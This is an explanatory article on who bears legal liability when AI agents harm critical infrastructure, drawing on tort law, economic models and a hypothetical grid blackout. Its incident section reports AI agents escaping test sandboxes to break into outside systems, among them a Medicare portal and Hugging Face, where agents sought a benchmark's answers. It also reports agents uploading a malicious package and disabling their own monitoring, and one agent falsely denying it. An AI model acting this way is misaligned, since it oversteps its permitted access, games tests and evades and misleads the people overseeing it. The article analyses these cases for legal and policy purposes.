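# Liability for harm from AI systems with access to critical infrastructure: who pays, when and how much

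## What are the three questions, and why does infrastructure make them hard?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for, or otherwise answer for, harm to others. Where no such duty exists, whoever suffered the loss bears it. Courts and legislators worked out liability rules long ago for cars, drugs and explosives, and now have to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that can reach a power grid, a water utility, a hospital network or a payment system. Some of these systems are agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy management and financial services among the settings where an agent's failure could do harm before anyone can step in.

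Liability has two purposes, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves the cost of an accident from the victim to someone else. Deterrence works because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) is mainly concerned with deterrence, and argues that the prospect of court judgments and costly settlements can push AI companies towards safer practice. Other measures can serve one purpose without the other, as when a public fund compensates victims but gives no company a reason to be careful, or a fine deters companies but pays victims nothing.

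Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets people who have been harmed sue for damages in civil court. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have largely developed case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. Tort duties do not depend on a contract, so a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. An American victim has three main routes to damages.

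Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a developer (the company that trains an AI model) tested its model as well as a careful developer would and still missed the flaw, it is not liable for negligence. To decide what counts as reasonable, courts look at precedent, expert opinion and industry custom, and they often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

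Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture, instructions or warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of rules that ignore fault and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state, although lawyers often call it strict liability. It may not cover AI at all. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts treated software as a product, there would be gaps, because product liability applies only to goods that someone has sold or distributed commercially. A model can do damage while its developer is still using it in-house, or after a thief has copied it.

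Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took care. The form that matters most for AI covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out a test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that courts often consult. As reproduced in course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, the test requires that the activity create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be "one of common usage". Shavell (2024) argues that courts should drop the common-usage condition, which the first Restatement appears to have invented. Under that condition, an AI developer might meet the test where its customers would not, because only a handful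 of firms train the most capable models, while using them is becoming ordinary for businesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the development of the most capable models could conceivably qualify. They also expect resistance, since courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically stop applying this liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its control.

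### Infrastructure, access and types of failure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The definition covers physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety (*Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it is still the most commonly cited statutory definition, federal agencies work with 16 designated sectors, and private companies own and run much of the infrastructure in those sectors. Congress was concerned with attacks rather than accidents, and the section gives nobody a right to sue. The definition is still a convenient boundary because it identifies systems by the consequences of losing them.

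An AI system's access to such infrastructure is granted if the owner or operator gave it on purpose, as when a utility connects an agent to its control room. It is unauthorised if the system obtained it without the owner's permission. Careful engineers keep granted access narrow. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes "least privilege", in which the deployer (the company or person that puts the model to work in a product, service or task) lists the few actions and connections the system needs and blocks everything else. The paper also describes how a system might exploit a software flaw to escape a closed test environment, and Ramakrishnan mentions a model that has already escaped from the company using it and caused mischief outside.

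Failures also differ in type. A malfunction is a failure to do a task as designed, for example because of a bug or an unfamiliar input. Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour directed at something the developer or user did not intend. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) draw much the same distinction between "capabilities failures" and alignment failures. They expect more capable systems to malfunction less often, but think misaligned behaviour by those systems may do more damage. Bengio and colleagues, however, class both kinds as malfunctions, so a statute or insurance policy that relies on the term should define it.

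| | Malfunction | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Granted access | An input that the designers never foresaw trips a chemical plant's AI scheduling software, and the cooling stops. | A hospital tells an agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent cancels the appointments of the patients who are hardest to place. |
| Unauthorised access | An agent testing its own company's network misreads an address, and its probes crash the pump controls of a water utility. | A user tells an agent to make money, and the agent breaks into bank accounts. |

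The bank accounts example comes from van der Merwe and colleagues, and the chemical plant example is adapted from one by Gipiškis and colleagues. The hospital and water utility examples are invented.

Access matters most for the infrastructure operator, the body that runs the grid, plant, network or hospital. If the operator granted access, a court can ask whether that was a sensible choice. An operator whose systems an agent broke into is more likely to be among the victims, though it may have been careless. The type of failure affects what a claimant can prove. Sometimes nobody will be able to establish the type with confidence, because even developers often cannot meaningfully explain why a model behaved as it did, as Bengio and colleagues report.

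### The three questions

After a harm of this sort a court has to answer three questions, and a legislature can try to answer them in advance.

1. Who pays? The candidates are the developer, the deployer, the infrastructure operator and the user, and more than one of them may be liable for the same harm.
2. When does liability attach? This means both what the victim must show (carelessness, a defect, or only that the AI system caused the harm) and how early the law can step in: after the harm, after a near miss, or before anything has gone wrong.
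3. How much is owed? The answer depends on which losses count, on whether a court may add a sum to punish or deter, and on what the liable company can actually pay.

The answers to the three questions depend on one another. For example, the choice of who pays also affects how much victims recover. A very strict rule does little for victims if the only company it reaches is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes. Arnold (2023) raised a version of this problem in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate. The companies nearest to the harm tend to be sued first, yet they are often smaller than the developer and less able to prevent the failure. Arnold recommended joint and several liability, a rule that lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of several liable parties, who then settle shares among themselves.

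### An invented blackout

The running example is an invented case. An electric utility uses an AI agent to help balance its grid, which means matching supply to demand from moment to moment. An integrator, a company that assembles products from other companies' technology, built the agent on a developer's general-purpose model. The utility gave the agent access to its control systems. The agent takes an action that nobody ordered, which leaves 10 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, unserved for 24 hours, or 240 gigawatt-hours in total. Twelve people die, and the event destroys equipment worth $60 million.

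Under the earlier definitions, the integrator is a deployer, and the utility is both the infrastructure operator and a deployer, since it uses the AI itself. The agent was granted its access. The facts do not specify whether the agent malfunctioned or pursued something its makers did not intend, because investigators might well be unable to tell and the law may treat the two possibilities differently.

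A storm or an ordinary software bug could black out the same area, but an AI system changes how the blackout is traced to a responsible company. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Mark Geistfeld, who is helping to draft ALI principles on the subject, on the features of AI likely to raise hard questions. The blackout involves four of them: opaque decision-making, a supply chain with many layers, systems that serve many purposes, and growing autonomy.

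### What infrastructure adds

Infrastructure failures spread. Congress recorded in the 2001 act that business and government depend on an "interdependent network" that includes energy, water, finance, telecommunications and transport. In the blackout, water pumps, card terminals and phone masts would stop as their backup power ran out, though their owners had nothing to do with the agent. AI adds another way for failures to spread, because unconnected operators may rely on the same model. Weil and colleagues expect most agents to run, at least at first, on a small number of general-purpose models, and they warn that the failure of one model could then affect many applications. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore advise backup systems that do not depend on whatever made the original fail. When failures spread, it is also harder to prove what caused a particular harm. If one of the twelve dead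 was a patient in a hospital whose emergency generator did not start, the utility's lawyers will attribute the death to the generator's failure.

Many victims have no contract with anyone responsible. The utility's customers have a contract with the utility, but not with the integrator or the developer. A pedestrian hit at a dark junction may have no contract with any of them. People who deal with a company can at least ask for a warranty, or for a lower price in return for bearing some risk, but strangers have only tort law. The companies in the chain do have contracts with one another, and Arnold warns that a powerful developer can use them to pass the cost of its own liability to smaller firms that had no control over the model and could never pay.

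The kind of loss is another difficulty. A day without power closes shops and stops production lines, and lost business is by far the larger part of the bill. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. Negligence law is poorly suited to it because, as Ramakrishnan notes, companies' duty to take care against causing it applies only in narrow circumstances. The ALI project does not fill the gap, because its drafters have confined it to bodily injury and property damage. Principles of that scope would cover the twelve deaths and the $60 million of equipment, but not most of what the closed businesses lost.

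Finally, infrastructure operators are already regulated. If a utility broke a safety rule, a court will usually count that heavily against it. Compliance is necessary but doesn't protect the utility from liability unless the legislature has provided otherwise. Courts can therefore use existing rules to judge whether the utility took reasonable care, but they have far fewer rules by which to judge the developer. Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of model development "anemic". There is some risk that the utility becomes easier to blame because it is subject to more rules, even where the flaw was in the model. Infrastructure regulation also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service describes a federal effort that relies heavily on voluntary partnerships with private owners, and in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the framework under which owners and officials had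 shared information about risks in confidence.

### The timing problem

Courts award damages ex post, after the harm, and some infrastructure failures are too large to repair or pay for afterwards. The threat of damages can still influence a company ex ante, before the harm, but only if the company expects to pay them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can lose no more than it has, however large the disaster, that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. Weil and colleagues give the failure of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure as an example of a loss that could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Arnold proposes fitting the timing of legal duties to the harm. Under this proposal, the law should reward quick detection and repair where people can contain and repair the damage, and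 demand more before an AI system goes into use where they cannot, as when a failure upsets a complex financial system. But governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too soon, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Courts avoid part of this dilemma by judging each case on events that have already happened, which is an advantage with a technology that changes this fast. That does not help with a failure that must not happen even once, and both Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the basis of AI liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability cannot replace regulation in advance.

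## What have AI agents already done to outside systems, and what followed in law?

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents had entered other people's computer systems. The best-documented cases happened while a developer was testing a model, so the developer was also the deployer and had no customer to share the blame. The two incidents with the longest legal aftermath involved OpenAI. In June one of its agents got into an Australian government health portal, and in July a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

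### The Medicare statistics portal

As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out as a timeline, show that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then succeeded in getting non-public data through the Medicare portal, a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. Services Australia runs both the portal and Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the breach happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

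The agent read internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it read patient records or deleted anything, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held no individual medical histories or bank details, as the Cyprus Mail reported. The loss was mainly the cost of the response, in which Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to confirm the weakness and the government set up a taskforce.

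OpenAI's description, that its models "took actions we did not intend", fits misaligned behaviour, since the agent was competently pursuing the data it had been asked to find. Dana McKay of RMIT University, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called that label "a bit disingenuous", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. A claimant's lawyer would probably argue the same. If OpenAI trained the agent to persist, the fact that it kept going after being blocked looks more like a consequence of design than an accident.

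In a damages claim, OpenAI could also argue that Services Australia had been careless, although that would not excuse the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice that email, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox for security tips from the public.

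ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that the taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to refer the matter to the police. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age why a prosecution would be hard. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires intention or knowledge. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can have neither. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge on the company's part, although the company neither ordered nor foresaw the act.

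No prosecution followed. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary of other outlets' reporting. The summary also states that the agent broke no current law, which goes too far. The police had not investigated whether it did, and Marles had said in September that the breach raised that question.

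On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One concerns a possible offence for a company that develops a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", according to the official text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence would avoid Hattie's difficulty, because a prosecutor would need to show only that the developer had been careless. That standard is close to negligence, but the penalty would be criminal and the victim would receive nothing from it. So far the government has agreed only to explore the idea. It also plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The prime minister, Anthony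 Albanese, did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the new rules.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that fines would change much, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. His concern is the reverse of the judgment-proof problem, since a defendant that can easily pay a fine may not be deterred by it.

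### Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the company might be hosting the test's answers and went to get them instead of solving the problems. The investigation found about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

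Hugging Face said the agents had opened five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and had not affected other customer-facing models or data. Its investigators also found two flaws in its software. Hugging Face decided not to sue. Whatever its reasons, a lawsuit would have brought it modest damages and a public argument about its own security.

Government lawyers acted instead. Fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve evidence by 3 August, according to Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). Such a request does not determine liability, but it matters in cases about AI agents because nearly all the evidence of what an agent did, and of what its developer knew, is on the developer's computers. That month a coalition of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could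 show it was in control. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

California went furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, serving a subpoena in October and suing OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

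Much of the complaint is about foreseeability. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported, and at the time it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". Bonta argues that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, had removed safeguards from the models it was testing, and in the preceding weeks had ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out. On the safeguards, one can fairly reply that a developer can hardly measure how dangerous a model is while the model refuses to do anything dangerous. But testing without safeguards makes containment more important.

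Each similar incident also makes it harder to argue surprise. According to the complaint, another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In a negligence case, showing that competitors have the same problem would help a defendant because industry custom counts, but it would also make it difficult to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

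California wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It is not seeking damages on behalf of Hugging Face. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations against each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than that every day on searching its records for misaligned behaviour. The penalties might be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people who received a misleading statement, but the court order is probably still the more serious threat to the company.

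The nuisance claim is also unusual because it rests largely on danger to people whom no agent has yet harmed. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure at risk, and the complaint says that almost anything connected to the internet could be affected next time. Unlike Kwon, the complaint argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. No court has ruled on these arguments.

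### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and classed the behaviour as misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide anything.

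These cases don't fit neatly into the distinction between malfunction and misaligned behaviour, because the harm required both a human mistake and a model's bad judgement. This may help claimants, because the human mistake is easier to prove. An engineer can use a network log to show that somebody connected a hacking test to the internet, while even a team of researchers might fail to explain why a model disregarded the evidence in front of it. If the mistake was careless, and careful engineers would have worried about that kind of break-in, the claimant may not need to explain the model's behaviour.

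The intrusion by Meta's model, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), involved an outside evaluator, Irregular. Developers often bring in such firms for an independent opinion of a model. When a test goes wrong, the developer can blame the evaluator's test environment, the evaluator can blame the developer's model, and the victim has no contract with either. Each company's share of responsibility depends on who controlled the network connection, who was watching the agent, and what the two companies had agreed. If a court held both liable, joint and several liability would spare the victim the dispute over their shares.

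*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (*The Indian Express*, 2026) reports that Google's models entered the systems of three companies. These models were also under test, which has legal consequences for all four developers. For example, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that was not on sale, so a victim would have trouble bringing a product liability claim even in a state whose courts treat software as a product. A negligence claim would be more promising.

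### Agents in ordinary use

In a small Australian case that did not involve a test, a user asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* presents the case as a glimpse of what may happen as agents gain more access. The sums are trivial, but the same conduct would lead to a serious lawsuit if it removed a patient from a fully booked operating theatre. The question of who pays is also sharper here than in the Medicare breach, because the person who lost a place could blame the user who gave the instruction, the company that supplied the agent, the developer of the model, or the gym for its weak software.

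Agents that were granted access have also caused trouble. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

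OpenAI was developer, deployer and operator at once, so there was nobody to sue. In the invented blackout, the same behaviour would lead the utility and the developer to blame each other, and both might have a point. The utility would say that it had installed monitoring, as a careful operator should, and that the model had disabled it. The developer would ask what the utility's staff had told the agent to do, and why an agent that balances the grid had permission to access the alarms.

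None of the agents described here cut off power, water or hospital care. The potential scale of such harm is easier to judge from failures of ordinary software, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers at airlines and hospitals in July 2024.

### Why courts have decided so little

Civil courts mostly deal with losses, and these incidents caused few. The Medicare agent left a test file and a lot of work for the security staff, and the agents at Hugging Face opened five datasets. The agents had no permission to enter either system, so there was also no contract between operator and developer to dispute. A victim with little to recover has good reason to accept an apology and a technical report rather than sue.

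Some victims may not know that they have a claim. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, but Reuters reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion. This discretion gives developers considerable influence over who can sue. California alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of the 80 were attacks, and many probably harmed nobody.

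Judges may therefore get their first chance to settle basic points of AI liability in cases unrelated to infrastructure. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms, and patients have sued health insurers over AI systems that allegedly refused to cover care their doctors had recommended. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the industry is still working out what careful practice is.

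## Who should pay: developer, deployer, infrastructure operator or user?

In most of the 2026 incidents a developer was testing its own model, so there was little doubt which company to blame. But utilities, hospitals and banks usually buy their AI from someone else. The hypothetical blackout involves three companies, and a real one could easily involve more.

### The chain of parties

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
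|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training methods, test results, and faults that customers report | The model's training and safeguards and, if it hosts the model, updates and shutdown |
| Fine-tuner, which trains an existing model further for a special purpose | Its own data and tests, rarely the developer's | Changes to the model's behaviour |
| Integrator | How the model connects to tools, memory and other software | The agent's standing instructions, tools and approval steps |
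| Cloud host | Accounts, traffic and computing load | Whether the system keeps running |
| Deployer | The task, and the agent's record at it | Whether to use the agent, and how closely to supervise it |
| Infrastructure operator | The state of the plant or network, and what a wrong action would do to it | Permissions, physical safety devices and manual fallback |
| User | The request, and what the agent reports back | The instruction, and sometimes the approval of single actions |

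One organisation can have several of these roles, as the utility does in the blackout, where its control-room staff are also the users. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor in the chain fully understands how the system works.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. A court could then assign liability for a failed layer to the company that controls it. This would help when one layer has plainly failed, but agents can also fail through a combination of layers. For example, three choices that might be harmless alone could together cause harm: the developer released a model that tends to persist when blocked, the integrator gave the agent a tool for overriding limits, and the utility left that tool switched on.

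Another risk is that blame falls on the person closest to the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists would place liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. A party that has to pay for accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. If the wrong party is liable, cheap precautions will not be taken.

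The test is simple when one party's precautions can replace another's. Suppose either the integrator or the utility could run a program that checks every command the agent sends, and a second check would add nothing. The program costs $3 million a year and prevents $4 million of expected harm, so one of them should run it. But if the two companies split all damages equally, whichever one paid for the program would reduce its own expected damages by only $2 million, so neither would buy it.

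Buiten, de Streel and Peitz prove the general version in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022). Let C be the total two equally capable parties spend on care, p(C) the probability of an accident and X the harm. The parties should keep spending until one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, or p′(C)X = −1. A party that pays half the damages stops at p′(C)X/2 = −1, where another dollar would still prevent two dollars of expected harm.

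Often, however, one party's care is useless without the other's. Buiten and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs both reliable sensors and working software. Identifying the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply does not help in such cases, and each party may also take too little care because it doubts that the other will do its part. They propose charging each careless party for the expected harm its carelessness adds. Suppose an accident would cost €1 million, and its probability is 3 per cent if both parties take care and 5 per cent if either does not. A party at fault would pay €400,000 after an accident. At a probability of 5 per cent, that is €20,000 on average, which equals the extra two percentage points of risk multiplied by €1 million. Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult to apply, because a court would have to know both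 probabilities.

Most infrastructure probably lies between these cases. For example, a grid agent might cause an expected loss of $10 million a year, all of it suffered by outsiders. The developer can cut the loss by 40 per cent by retraining the model for $1 million. The operator can halve whatever loss remains by installing an interlock, a device that blocks dangerous commands, for $0.5 million. The example assumes for now that both companies know these figures, can pay what they owe, and make no deal with each other.

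| Who pays damages | Developer's fix | Operator's interlock | Expected loss left | Loss plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer only | Yes | No | $6 million | $7 million |
| Operator only | No | Yes | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Both, with 60 per cent on the developer | Yes | Yes | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Only a party that was careless | Yes | Yes | $3 million | $4.5 million |

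If only the developer is liable, it spends $1 million improving the model to avoid $4 million in damages. An interlock would save the developer another $3 million, but the operator has no reason to buy one. If only the operator is liable, it buys the interlock, and the developer leaves the model as it is.

If the developer and the operator split damages in fixed shares, both take precautions only if the developer's share is between a half and five sixths. With the interlock installed, the developer's fix prevents another $2 million of loss. A developer that pays half the damages would spend $1 million on the fix to save $1 million, so it may skip the fix. An operator that pays less than a sixth of the damages drops the interlock, because its share of the $3 million saved is less than the interlock's $0.5 million cost.

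Liability for carelessness also leads the companies to adopt both the fix and the interlock, provided the court knows that these precautions were available and worth their cost. A developer that skipped the fix would save $1 million but face at least $2 million in expected damages. But once both companies are careful, neither owes anything, and the victims bear the remaining $3 million a year.

Companies could make up for a bad liability rule by contract. A developer that bore all the liability could offer to pay for the interlock, or refuse to supply any utility without one. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) explains that such deals often fail because negotiation is costly and companies along the supply chain have different information about the system. For example, a utility that has never seen the developer's test results cannot tell that a $1 million fix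 exists.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses game theory to model one developer and several competing firms that build on its technology. It assumes that only those firms bear the cost of accidents, because the developer does not fully control how they further train and deploy the model. That is a fair reason to spare the developer when a firm introduced the flaw, but a poor one when the flaw was in the model from the start and one repair would protect every firm.

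### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The law professor Anat Lior has argued for applying this rule to AI. As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises the argument, whoever is behind an AI agent would be strictly liable for what it does, which could include both the developer and the deployer.

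A practical advantage of the analogy is that a utility could not reduce its legal risk by replacing a night-shift controller with an agent, because it would keep the liability it had for the controller. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an employer takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case they describe, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64 per cent at fault.

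A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without the analogy. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. According to Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

But an employer is normally liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and the law does not treat an AI agent as capable of committing one. A court would have to ask whether a human doing the same thing would have been careless, a test that fits poorly with a system that issues thousands of commands a minute. It would also have to decide which company was the employer, because the utility gives the agent its tasks, while the developer trained it and is the only one that can retrain it.

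Employers can also influence staff in ways that deployers can't influence AI. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties might not work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. A liable utility could still narrow the agent's permissions or stop using it, but it could do little to change how the agent tends to behave.

*Operational Agency* (2026) avoids the analogy and treats an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people around it. A tendency to evade limits would count against the developer's design choices, but the developer might not be liable if a user deliberately defeated sound safeguards. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that people run agents through specially formed companies, so that each agent has an identifiable owner. Because these companies would have limited liability, owners would have an incentive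 to put risky agents into companies with few assets. The paper argues that courts already have ways to hold such owners liable, and that legislatures could remove the limit if that proved necessary.

### Dividing damages by fault

Under this rule, a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and each defendant pays that percentage of the damages. A Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 divides fault this way between developers and deployers for one class of AI claims, those for discrimination by automated decision systems. The rule is appealing because a party that did more wrong pays more. It also works well in the grid example if the jury gets the percentages roughly right.

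To test how ordinary Americans assign fault when an AI system is involved, Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 online participants two scenarios each and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 per cent of participants who passed the attention checks put some of the fault on the AI in at least one scenario. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

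When the AI was removed as a party, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it. Some of this was arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises everyone's share. But in 26 of the 95 answers where the researchers could correct for this, the user or victim still got more than a proportional share. One participant first put 40 per cent on the deployer, 35 on the user, 15 on the AI and 10 on the victim. Without the AI, the same participant put 30 per cent on the deployer, 45 on the user and 25 on the victim.

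In the scenario most like an infrastructure case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. On average, participants assigned 41 per cent of the fault to the victim. A hospital that had postponed a security update could expect to be blamed similarly.

The respondents answered a survey individually, without hearing lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and none of the scenarios involved physical infrastructure. The study also treats developer and deployer as a single party, on the ground that two companies can settle their shares by contract, so it gives no evidence on how a jury would divide fault between a utility and the developer of its model.

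### Letting the victim collect from any liable party

Joint and several liability keeps each party's percentage of fault but changes who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example. A victim who is 1 per cent at fault has lost $100,000, one defendant is 98 per cent at fault, and another is 1 per cent at fault but much richer. The victim can collect the full $99,000 from the richer defendant, which must then try to recover most of it from the other.

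Suppose a court awards $100 million for the blackout and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the utility, 30 per cent to the developer and 20 per cent to the integrator, which has only $5 million. The victims receive $85 million if each party pays only its own share, and the full $100 million under joint and several liability. American courts and statutes usually divide a missing share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault, so the utility would pay about $59.4 million and the developer about $35.6 million.

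Arnold's main argument for the rule, in his 2023 statement to the Senate, was that victims seldom know who in the chain was responsible, while the companies have the records and the resources to bargain over their shares. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that any party the rule does not make liable will invest too little in prevention.

Under joint and several liability, a company slightly at fault may have to pay for one that was reckless. Many states have reduced this problem by applying the rule only to a defendant with at least 50 or 51 per cent of the fault. In an AI case, that threshold could prevent the rule from ensuring that victims are fully compensated, because fault is likely to be split among so many companies that none reaches half. Without a threshold, the developer of a popular model would effectively be insuring every poorly funded firm that builds on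 it, and might respond by refusing to supply small integrators or by staying out of infrastructure.

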